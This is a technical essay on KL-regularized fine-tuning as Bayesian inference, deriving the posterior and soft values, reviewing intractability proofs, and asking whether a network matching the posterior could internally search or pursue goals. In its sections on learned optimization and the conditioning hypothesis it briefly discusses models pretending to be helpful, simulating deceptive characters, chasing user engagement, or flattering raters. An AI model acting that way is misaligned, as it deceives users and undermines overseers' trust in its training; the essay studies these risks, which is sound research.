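# KL-regularized training as Bayesian inference, and what it says about a network's internal computation

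## The Bayesian result and the question it leaves open

KL-regularized training is a standard way of adapting a language model to a task or to people's preferences. Developers start from a model that predicts text, reward it for outputs they like, and subtract a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from the original model's. The best possible fine-tuned model is given by Bayes' rule, where the original model is the prior, the reward acts as the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior. This formula describes the probabilities of texts. Researchers disagree about how much it reveals about the internal computation that produces those probabilities, including whether a network that matches the posterior could still search through plans or pursue a goal.

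A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the network defines a distribution π(x) over texts. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, until it assigns high probability to a large body of human writing. The result is the base model, written π₀.

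A base model continues text of every kind, including offensive and mistaken text. To change this, developers choose a reward function r(x) that gives each text a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a program that checks the answer. The training algorithm then samples texts from the model, scores them, and changes the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely.

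A model trained only to maximize reward can lose the variety in its text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model that maximizes only expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward function is perfect. With a pass-or-fail checker, many texts tie for the top score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a model that always repeats one correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers.

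The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log π(x) − log π₀(x)]

Here E_π means the average over texts that π generates. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if π gives any probability to a text that π₀ rules out entirely. KL-regularized training maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

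where the positive number β sets the price, in reward, of moving away from the base model.

### Deriving the posterior

Take the distribution that multiplies the base model's probability for each text by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z

The constant Z is the sum of π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log π*(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Now measure how far an arbitrary distribution π is from π*, and substitute:

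KL(π‖π*) = E_π[log π(x) − log π*(x)]

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first two terms on the right are −J(π)/β. Multiplying through by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The term β·log Z is the same for every π, so raising J means lowering the divergence from π*. J reaches its maximum, β·log Z, only at π*. The argument predates language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof and traces it to work that treats control problems as inference. It also notes that the same mathematical argument justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian posteriors.

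Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with base-model probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, about 2.72 and about 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, which sum to a Z of about 1.98. Dividing by Z gives the posterior, about 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The table compares this posterior with two alternatives and gives divergences in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

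| Distribution over the three answers | Expected reward | KL from base model | J at β = 1 | KL from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Posterior (0.35, 0.27, 0.37) | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Always the third answer (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 0.99 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to log Z, about 0.68, apart from rounding. Always giving the best answer earns the most reward but ranks last, because the KL penalty exceeds the gain in reward. Halving β to 0.5 squares the factors, so the third answer's factor rises from about 7.4 to about 55. The posterior becomes about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71.

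Korbak and colleagues explain why the word "Bayesian" fits. Subtracting a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero leaves the posterior unchanged. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and at β = 1 their exponentials are about 0.14, 0.37 and 1. These can be read as the chances that a judge approves each answer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer given that the judge approved it, which is again 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. Dymetman shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the posterior approaches the base model conditioned on passing as β shrinks, and the relative probabilities of the passing answers stay the same. If the base model passes 10% of the time, a β of about 0.23 gives a posterior that passes 90% of the time. If it passes half the time, a β of 0.45 is enough.

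### What the theorem needs

The derivation lets π range over all distributions, but training can reach only those that some setting of the network's weights produces. If π* is not among them, the best reachable model is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), which can be quite unlike π*. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible three-token sequences and a checker that passes a sequence when its first and last tokens agree. The model's last token could depend only on the middle token, not directly on the first. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The base model conditioned on passing gives about half its probability to the other six passing sequences.

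The theorem identifies the maximum of J, but training also has to reach it, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Dymetman gave the toy model the missing connection so that it could represent the target exactly, but gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when β was very small.

The result also depends on which prompts appear in training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the objective one prompt at a time, since the total is an average over prompts and each has its own posterior. A prompt that never appears in training contributes nothing to J. The network's response to it depends on how the weights generalize, which the formula doesn't describe.

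In practice, developers often stop training early, weaken the penalty or drop it altogether. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that common algorithms optimize substitutes that only approximate J. One reason to weaken the penalty is that it can reduce accuracy. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger β delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but produced substantially lower accuracy. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that models under standard penalties can still collapse onto a few kinds of answer, and attributes this to the direction of the divergence, which only weakly penalizes dropping answers that the base model would have given. At the exact optimum, though, two answers with equal reward keep the odds they had in the base model. If training eliminates one of them, the model has not reached the posterior, and the Bayesian formula does not describe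 its outputs, let alone its internal computation.

### A target without a network

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the formula that fine-tuning contains two separate problems, modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing a target distribution. A designer can define the target by exponentiating a reward or, for a dialogue system that must never curse, by setting the probability of every text that contains a curse to zero and rescaling the rest. Inference means producing samples from the target. Variational inference looks for the weights whose distribution is closest to the target, and KL-regularized training is one example. Sampling methods leave the base model's weights unchanged and are applied during generation. The simplest is filtering, which discards an unacceptable output and draws again. A fine-tuned model can therefore perform poorly because the designer chose the wrong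 target or because training approximated the target badly.

Korbak and colleagues call the posterior non-parametric. It is defined mathematically, but no one has a set of weights that corresponds to it, and the network may be unable to represent it with any weights. The derivation doesn't involve layers, activations or weights, and filtering and fine-tuning can have the same target distribution but use very different mechanisms.

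Readers who discussed the paper online accepted the algebra but disagreed about whether the posterior is worth aiming for. One objected that the best action is not random, that anyone who wants variety should put it into the reward, and that staying close to web text mainly serves to slow the model's drift so that the reward model stays accurate. Another answered that human feedback on hard questions will probably never be reliable. In this reader's view, the penalty guards against exploiting errors in the feedback and also lets people read the feedback as picking out one conditional distribution of the base model. A third reader raised the case of a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person. Its results depend on outside replies, so the optimum is no longer just a distribution over the model's own text.

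### Search, amortized computation and goals

Much of the debate about networks' internal computation uses a definition from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Internal search here means generating candidates, scoring them against that objective and selecting among them. They say that whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure" and can't be settled by its behavior. A bottle cap, for example, was optimized by its designer to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm.

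The same paper separates the objective that a system uses inside its search from its "behavioral objective", the one an observer could infer from its actions. Everything has a behavioral objective, the bottle cap included, if only the objective of doing whatever it in fact does. The posterior formula allows a similar move. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β·log Z

If almost any fine-tuned model is substituted for π*, the equation gives a reward for which that model is the exact posterior, provided the model gives some probability to the same texts as the base model. Calling a network a posterior therefore conveys almost no information until someone specifies the reward in advance and checks the outputs against it. Even a successful check shows only that an observer can describe the outputs using that reward, not that anything inside the network represents it.

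Amortized computation is the main alternative to search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, takes the term from Bayesian statistics. A direct method works out the answer to each new problem when it arises, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortized method uses training to fit a function from problems to answers, then solves each new problem with one pass through that function. The two should fail differently, because a direct method given more computing time can arrive at behavior unlike anything it produced before, while an amortized method is only as good as its generalization from training.

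KL-regularized training looks amortized because one set of weights has to serve every prompt, but the post cautions that for some problems the best learned function may itself run a search. Conjecture expects the fixed number of layers in current networks to make powerful search hard within a single pass. It sees more room for search across passes, because the model takes the tokens it has already written as input. A commenter replied that nobody knows what search requires of an architecture, and that the space of layered networks is large enough to leave the question open. I side with the commenter, at least until someone investigates.

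A goal-directed circuit is a set of internal components that represent an outcome and causally steer the outputs toward it across varied situations. This is close to what *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls agency: preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and behavior that brings the preferred states about. Search and goals can each exist without the other. A network could search briefly for the most likely ending of a sentence and have no further goal. It could also use learned reflexes to steer toward a represented outcome without comparing candidates. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they did not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

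### Three claims and what the theorem supports

People who cite the Bayesian result may have any of these claims in mind:

- Posterior matching: on a stated set of prompts, the network's output probabilities equal or approximate π*.
- Conditioned prediction: the network still works by predicting text, and fine-tuning has changed only the circumstances under which it predicts.
- Absence of search and goals: nothing inside the network compares candidates against a criterion or steers toward a represented outcome.

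The theorem concerns only posterior matching. For the prompt with three answers, three different programs could produce the same output distribution. The first stores the numbers 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 and samples from them. The second performs a small internal search: it lists the answers, runs a stored copy of the reward function on each, multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β) and samples in proportion to the products. The third predicts what a text would contain if a judge had approved it. Because J depends only on output probabilities, all three programs reach its maximum of about 0.68. If training favors one program over another, the reason must be the architecture, the starting weights or the course of training.

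Conditioned prediction does not rule out search either. A good predictor of human text has to predict people who plan, so Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, expect pretrained models to acquire machinery for long-term optimization. They also warn that a predictor might search over algorithms internally to manage its own computation. A network that does no search could be a loose collection of heuristics rather than a model of the world under some condition.

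### Where the positions divide

The 2023 work gave the middle claim its usual name, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis." It holds that fine-tuning on human feedback yields a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than some sort of agent. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain. Much of their safety plan depends on it, because developers who have a predictor can look for a safe condition to impose, whereas an agent that optimizes for reward may go on doing so under any condition. They think the main problem is that it is very hard to know which of the two training has produced. They sketch two ways training could produce an agent. It could take the machinery a model used to predict helpful agents, strip away the rest, and use that machinery to compute the model's own actions. Or the right condition could be more complex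 to encode than an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself what earns reward, and training could produce the simpler of the two. They think the hypothesis is much more likely to hold if the result of training depends strongly on where it started, because it starts from a model that they take to be a predictor.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are more hopeful about the KL penalty. In *Interactions with other approaches*, their chapter on fine-tuning, they write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the conditioning hypothesis true. This follows easily if "conditional" describes the network's output distribution, but not if it describes how the network works, because the search program above has the same outputs as the predictor.

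The chapter warns that training for helpfulness might produce the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but might equally produce "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both are consistent with a high reward. The posterior for each training prompt is unique, so the two conditions can coexist only where they lead to the same texts or where training has not fixed the probabilities. They lead to different texts on other prompts, where the difference matters most. Some rewards also don't correspond to a clear condition. A reward for images with a cat in them corresponds to "there is a cat in the frame", but a reward for beauty could correspond to a more beautiful world or to someone flattering the rater.

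A second group, writing mostly on forums, holds that a pure predictor has no goals of its own, because a goal would bias its predictions and the prediction objective pushes directly against bias. Conditioning such a model only changes its input, so the conditioned model should have no goals either. On this view, if the model outputs a deceptive character, it is no more responsible for the deception than the laws of physics are for a real liar's. The argument depends on the training objective, as one of its defenders showed with a thought experiment. One model is trained with rewards from a truth detector that reads its activations, and another is trained to copy the first one's outputs until the two match. The writer expected the first model to score higher on the detector, because training had shaped its internals to do so. If that is right, models with identical outputs can have different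 internals, so matching outputs are not enough to extend the argument from a pretrained model to a reward-trained one.

Marks and colleagues describe the current disagreement as a spectrum. The "operating system" view, at one end, is that the network is a neutral simulation engine and any goals belong to the characters it simulates, especially the Assistant that users talk to. The view at the other end is that the network has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate view is that fine-tuning adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If training rewarded user engagement, that mechanism could switch characters until one held the user's attention, and the whole system would pursue engagement even though no character did. Marks and colleagues do not settle the question, but they note that networks trained by reinforcement learning from random weights have learned to play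 chess at a superhuman level, so a network can pursue goals without simulating a character.

Others expect reward training to make a network plan whole outputs. They argue that pretraining scores each token as a prediction, but reward training scores the finished text, so it favors choosing every token for its effect on the result. One of them imagined a game in which human players always make the same weak move, and predicted that a model trained on reward would find the better move once it understood the game. A critic agreed, but argued that this wouldn't distinguish the model from a pure predictor, which might also produce the better move if given text saying that the player won. In the posterior, each token's probability depends on what may follow, through a quantity called the soft value, but this leaves open whether the network gets that information by planning or by recall.

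### Reading and changing activations

Researchers cannot tell from outputs which of these positions is right, so they look at activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict one piece of information from those numbers. For example, to test whether a model selects a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, they could record activations in the middle of many lines and train a probe to predict the last word. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can extract. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the last word, such as the topic.

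Activation patching tests whether a network uses a representation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies the activations at a chosen place from one run into the other, and lets the run finish. If the output switches to match the run that supplied the activations, that place carries something the output depends on. A related method adds a chosen pattern to the activations directly. Marks and colleagues cite work in which injecting patterns that normally accompany sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic text produced those behaviors in an assistant. Such experiments can show that a representation influences the output. To show that the network performs a search, a researcher also has to find several candidates, a score for each, and a selection that changes when the scores change. To show that a circuit is goal-directed, the researcher has to show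 that the representation concerns an outcome and that changing it redirects the outputs in many different situations, including ones where the steps toward that outcome differ.

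## A reward on the last word: why the posterior requires information about the future

A language model writes one token at a time, but a reward often depends on how the text ends, such as whether a couplet rhymes or a solution to an equation reaches the right number. The formula for the posterior gives probabilities for whole texts, so the probabilities for each token have to be derived from it. The derivation shows that the probabilities of early tokens depend on the rewards of the endings that could follow. A network that matches the posterior must therefore use information about those endings, although it might do so without planning.

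### From whole texts to next tokens

Let s be a partial text. The posterior probability that a text starts with s is the sum of π*(x) over all texts x that begin that way. Each term equals π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, and π₀(x) is π₀(s) times the base model's probability of finishing s in that particular way. Taking π₀(s) out of the sum leaves an average over the completions that the base model would write:

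π*(s) = π₀(s)·E[exp(r(x)/β) | s]/Z

The soft value of s is β times the logarithm of this average:

V(s) = β·log E[exp(r(x)/β) | s]

The probability of the next token a is π*(s+a)/π*(s), where s+a means s followed by a. The constant Z cancels, which leaves the next-token form of the posterior:

π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s)·exp((V(s+a) − V(s))/β)

A token becomes more likely than it was in the base model if adding it raises the soft value, and less likely if adding it lowers the soft value. Once a text is complete, nothing is left to average over and V is simply the reward. Before the first token, V equals β·log Z, the highest value that the training objective J can reach. Because next-token probabilities add up to one, the values also satisfy

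exp(V(s)/β) = Σ π₀(a|s)·exp(V(s+a)/β)

where the sum runs over all next tokens a. In principle, then, a program can start from the rewards of finished texts and work backward to the beginning.

The soft value gives more weight than the average reward does to rare completions with high rewards, because it averages exponentials of the reward. When β is very large, V is close to the base model's average reward from s onward. As β shrinks toward zero, V approaches the highest reward among the possible completions of s.

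### A two-token example

Suppose the base model starts a text with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, then writes an ending. A good ending follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for a good ending and 0 for any other, regardless of the first token.

The base model starts with A and ends well 0.9% of the time, and starts with B and ends well 5% of the time. Among the 5.9% of texts that end well, the share that starts with B is 0.05/0.059, or about 0.85. Conditioning on a good ending therefore makes B the usual opening, even though it is rare under the base model.

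A reward with a KL penalty has a milder effect. At β = 0.25, the factor for a good ending is exp(4), about 54.6. The average factor is 0.99 + 0.01·54.6, or about 1.54, after A and 0.5 + 0.5·54.6, or about 27.8, after B. Over both openings the average is about 4.16, so the posterior probability of B is 0.1·27.8/4.16, or about 0.67. The soft value is 0.36 before the first token, then 0.11 after A or 0.83 after B.

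The table compares the posterior with the base model and two other rules. One rule leaves the first token unchanged and adjusts only the ending. The other weights each token by the average reward of the base model's continuations from that token.

| Rule at β = 0.25 | Probability of B | Probability of a good ending | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Adjust the ending only | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
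| Weight tokens by average future reward | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Posterior | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Adjusting only the ending achieves about half of the maximum J. The base model almost never writes good endings for texts that start with A, so forcing such endings incurs a large KL penalty.

Some training algorithms use a target that resembles the third rule. They multiply a token's probability by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the average reward expected after the token minus the average expected before it. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that these token-by-token targets generally do not multiply together to give the posterior over whole responses. Using optimal soft values instead of advantages recovers the posterior. So an algorithm can use a reward and a KL penalty at every token and still have a different target from the Bayesian posterior.

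The same effect appears in ordinary language. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) considers conditioning a model on never using the word "malaria". The conditioned distribution must give less probability than the original model does to openings that lead naturally to the word, such as a sentence saying that mosquitoes raise the risk of something. A program that only blocks "malaria" when it is about to appear would leave those openings as common as before.

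Kim and colleagues tested this kind of late intervention on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, by requiring 30-token texts to contain "amazing". The base model produced such a text about 0.23% of the time. One sampler let the model generate 29 tokens freely, then forced "amazing" as the last token if the word had not yet appeared. Every text then contained the word, but the sampler's divergence from the conditioned distribution was 6.06. The unmodified base model's divergence is −log 0.0023, or about 6.07, so forcing the word hardly helped. The sampler and the base model assign identical probabilities to texts where "amazing" appears before the last token. Kim and colleagues reduced the divergence to 0.633 by training a model toward the conditioned distribution and then discarding any outputs that lacked the word.

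### Converting rewards into next-token scores

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) works out the general relation between autoregressive and energy-based models. An autoregressive model, such as a language model, assigns probabilities to the next token given the earlier ones. An energy-based model gives each whole sequence a score, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores over all sequences to get a probability. The posterior is an energy-based model whose score is log π₀(x) + r(x)/β.

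Their mapping starts by dividing the score of a sequence among its tokens. If the score depends only on the finished text, all of it can go to the last token. Write r(s,a) for the part that token a receives after s, with β set to 1. The next-token score is then

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s+a)

where V(s+a) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over the tokens that could come next. A token that ends the text has no future, so its score is just r(s,a). Exponentiating the scores and normalizing them at each step gives exactly the same distribution over texts as the energy-based model. When log π₀(a|s) is included in each token's score, the result is the next-token rule derived above.

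The mapping between r and the next-token scores q is one-to-one, but getting q from r takes far more computation than the reverse. A program can recover r from q by subtracting the value of the following step, in time proportional to the length of the text. Computing q from r requires a sum over possible futures, whose number grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues conclude that this explicit conversion is intractable and that a network has to approximate the result. They describe the network as both modelling the immediate score and learning the value of all future continuations "using only a backward-looking architecture".

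They also bound the damage from errors in the scores. If q* denotes the exact scores and T the maximum length, then

KL(network‖posterior) ≤ 2T·max|q* − q|

Suppose that no score is off by more than ε. At each step, the errors in the scores add at most ε to the divergence, and the errors in the normalizing constants add at most another ε, so the total over at most T steps is no more than 2εT. For texts of 500 tokens, errors of no more than 0.001 guarantee a divergence of at most 1 nat. But ε must cover the error on every possible partial text, so one badly scored context that the model almost never reaches can make the bound useless even if the true divergence is small.

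Blondel and colleagues combine this bound with an existing theorem to show that some transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can approximate q* as closely as desired, provided the width of its internal vectors grows with the vocabulary. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Their experiments used synthetic models small enough that a computer could sum over every sequence. They trained one network to score whole sequences and another to predict next tokens on the same data. Both reached the same minimum loss, and the mapping converted one network's scores into the other's.

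These results also bear on a dispute about ordinary pretraining. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that training on next-token prediction is short-sighted and can cause planning failures. Blondel and colleagues answer that a perfect next-token predictor already accounts for the future through V, so the failures must come from imperfect learning rather than from the objective. Their answer holds for the best possible predictor, but it does not show how close a real network comes to it.

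### Estimating the soft value while writing

A program can also sample from the posterior without changing the base model's weights. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps a set of partial texts and extends each by one token. A learned function, called a twist, estimates how promising each partial text is. The program copies promising texts, drops poor ones and repeats until the texts are complete. It then weights the finished texts by their actual reward, which corrects for errors in the twist's estimates more fully as the number of texts grows.

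Up to a constant, the ideal twist for a partial text is E[exp(r(x)/β) | s], the average that defines the soft value. Computing it exactly would again require summing over all futures, so Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it from the partial text alone. They present several training methods. One raises the network's estimates on the beginnings of texts drawn from the posterior and lowers them on beginnings that its current estimates favor too much.

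This procedure is an explicit search, but it runs outside the language model. The program can also multiply the base model's probability for each next token by the twist's estimate and sample once. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods on a small model that writes children's stories, requiring stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Drawing stories from the base model and discarding the failures can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When the base model proposed tokens, copying and dropping partial stories eventually gave nearly exact samples. When the twist was built into the token probabilities, the program needed far fewer stories, and copying and dropping made no noticeable difference, so the trained twist had largely replaced the comparison of candidates.

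They also measured how close several methods came to a posterior with a single sample. One method was PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that here minimizes the same divergence as KL-regularized training. It ended about 1 nat from the posterior on both toxic stories and one-star product reviews. In the third task, infilling, the model had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into 10 given ones. PPO ended about 19 nats away on average, and the best method was still 13 nats away. Part of the difference is probably that a specific continuation constrains the earlier words much more than a general tone does. But the infilling models also had to handle thousands of different continuations, while each of the other tasks had one fixed target, so the experiment does not isolate the difficulty of anticipating a specific ending.

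### Easy conditions

Some conditions require no such estimation. If a text must begin with a given phrase, the program supplies the phrase and lets the base model continue. The condition is already met when the model starts writing, so the program needs no information about how the text will continue.

Other conditions are easy because the base model is simple. If each token depends only on the one before it, as in a basic Markov model, then all partial texts that end in the same token and have the same number of tokens left have the same probabilities for what follows. A program can work backward from the last position, storing one value for each token at each position. With a vocabulary of 1,000 and a length of 20, this takes about 20 million steps. The same method works for conditions that a small automaton can check, such as whether a certain word has appeared, if the program also tracks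 the automaton's state.

A neural language model can respond to every earlier token, so any two partial texts may give different probabilities to the same continuation. The program would therefore need a separate value for each partial text, and at the same vocabulary and length there are about 10⁶⁰ of them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) explains that computing the probability that a text ends in "love" requires summing over all the sequences that could come before the word. If the tokens were independent, a single lookup would be enough.

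### When exact conditioning is intractable

A long sum doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since there might be a shortcut that avoids computing it. Kim and colleagues prove that in some cases no such shortcut exists, provided that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

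The proof uses logical formulas such as "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)". Setting the three variables to true, true and false satisfies this formula, while setting them to false, true and false does not. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every formula whether a satisfying assignment exists. The base model writes a formula, a separator and an assignment, and gives every such text nonzero probability, whether or not the assignment satisfies the formula. The posterior is the base model's distribution conditioned on the assignment satisfying the formula.

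Suppose a polynomial-time next-token model had exactly the conditioned distribution. It could begin a text with a given formula only if some assignment satisfied that formula, because otherwise no acceptable text would start that way. We could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable by feeding it to the model token by token, multiplying the probabilities, and checking whether the product is positive. This procedure would take polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP, so under that assumption no such model can exist.

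The argument builds on an earlier result. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) observes that standard language models do only a polynomial amount of computation per token, so they cannot represent distributions whose next-token probabilities are harder than that to compute. More training data and longer training do not remove the limit. A model could avoid it by storing answers in its weights, but the number of weights would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

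In Kim and colleagues' proof, the checker contains the logical problem. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that the calculation can be hard even with the simplest checker, if the base model is complicated enough. Their base model writes m random bits, which stand for an assignment to a formula with m variables. It then ends the text immediately if the bits satisfy the formula, and otherwise adds one filler token before ending. The checker only tests whether the text has m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker.

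The probability of that length is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Computing it exactly would therefore count the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. The formula above has three variables and five satisfying assignments out of eight, so the base model writes a text of the required length with probability 5/8. Three of the five start with false and two with true. A model conditioned only on length must therefore choose false as its first token with probability 3/5 instead of 1/2, because that is the fraction of solutions that start with false.

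Difficulty can also come from the order in which a text presents its information. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes documents that give a large number followed by its two prime factors. A program can easily produce such a document by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a next-token model has to write the product first. Its later computation depends only on the tokens already written, so it must then factor the product. If no efficient factoring algorithm exists, no efficient next-token model can reproduce the distribution for long numbers.

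The premise of Kim and colleagues' theorem remains unproved. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard form of the satisfiability problem requires exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* described the result that month. The premise could still be true, because the theorem requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm exist, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. For example, an algorithm that took 2 to the power √n steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, but it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

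### How much hardness matters in training

These proofs concern exact conditioning, which gives no probability to texts that fail. KL-regularized training with a positive β leaves them some probability, so a product of zero no longer identifies the unsatisfiable formulas. An exact next-token model would still solve a hard problem. Suppose the base model picks assignments uniformly, and an assignment earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. For any assignment, the ratio of its posterior probability to its base probability is exp(r/β) divided by the average of exp(r/β) over all assignments. Anyone with both models could check the assignment to find r, solve for the average, and use it to calculate how many assignments satisfy the formula.

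An approximate model can often ignore this. With 100 variables, one satisfying assignment and β = 0.25, the average is 1 plus about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. No experiment could distinguish the posterior from the output of a network that didn't use the formula at all. The posterior gives the satisfying assignment half of the probability only when β falls to about 0.014, and a network that matches it must then find that assignment. The strength of the penalty thus determines how much problem-solving the optimum requires. Developers who weaken the penalty to get higher accuracy also move the target toward distributions that may be intractable.

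Sampling can take little compute even when the exact next-token probabilities are intractable. For rewards between 0 and 1, a program can draft a complete text from the base model, keep it with probability exp((r(x) − 1)/β), and otherwise start again. The texts it keeps follow the posterior exactly, and the average number of drafts is exp(1/β)/Z. At β = 0.25 this average is at most 55, however hard the underlying problem is, and in the two-token example it is about 13. At β = 0.014 the upper limit is around 10³¹. The hardness theorems apply to a model that must commit to each token as it writes, but a model that can write and reject drafts before giving its answer can use this method to sample from the same distribution.

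The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with text length, without limit, for formulas and base models constructed to be hard. A particular network has a maximum text length, and ordinary language has regularities that these constructions lack. Pachet and Roy acknowledge that models often roughly satisfy requests for rhyme or meter, and suggest that intractability explains why a model may miss a line length by one syllable. Their results are consistent with such mistakes but don't establish the cause, since a model might also have learned syllable counts poorly. Nobody has shown that finding an English rhyme with a suitable meaning is hard in the way that the constructed formulas are.

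### What a match implies about the network

If a network matches the posterior exactly, its outputs contain information about future reward. Dividing its probability for a token by the base model's, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives V(s+a) − V(s), the change in soft value from adding that token. In the two-token example, training raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.67, which means B increases the soft value by about 0.47. The network had to produce that number before the ending existed. A correct update in this example requires the first token to depend on the reward the ending is likely to receive, so a fine-tuned model can be a Bayesian update of a text predictor and still look ahead.

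But the network does not have to consider the ending when it writes the first token. Training could have stored a preference for B in the weights because texts starting with B earned more reward. Similarly, a model trained against the word "malaria" might avoid mosquitoes because fine-tuning weakened the link between tropical settings and insects. Its activations would not have to represent the disease at that point. The learned twists of Zhao and colleagues fall between a stored preference and a search, because they calculate a value from the partial text without listing possible endings.

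Blondel and colleagues' mapping gives a value term for any next-token model, including a base model that has only learned to predict text, so the term is also not evidence of reward training, let alone of a goal. If the first line of a couplet ends in a word with few rhymes, a good predictor will change its expectations for the whole second line, because poets adjust the whole line to fit the rhyme. A soft value exists formally for both kinds of model, but this doesn't establish whether the network represents the final word in advance.

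We also can't use the hardness theorems to determine whether a network searches or relies on learned shortcuts. The theorems rule out every polynomial-time computation of the exact probabilities, including polynomial-time search. A network will therefore fail to compute the exact posterior on sufficiently hard inputs whether or not it searches, though either kind of computation might come close on easier ones.

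Changing the likely future can at least distinguish a fixed habit from something more flexible. Suppose a prompt reverses the odds in the two-token example, so that A leads to a good ending half the time and B only 1% of the time, while the base model's preference for A as an opening stays the same. The posterior probability of B drops from 0.67 to less than 0.01. A network with a stored preference for B would fail this test. A network that estimated endings from the prompt would pass, but so might one that had learned a broad enough set of associations between prompts and openings. To tell these two kinds of network apart, researchers have to look for a representation of the ending in the activations and intervene on it, as they have done with rhyming couplets.

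## Arithmetic and parity networks: the same outputs from different circuits

Networks trained on simple arithmetic are small enough for researchers to work out much of what happens inside them. Several studies have found that networks that give the same answers can compute them differently. In one case, two networks have exactly equal output probabilities, so no training objective based only on outputs could favor either.

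### Two ways to add on a clock face

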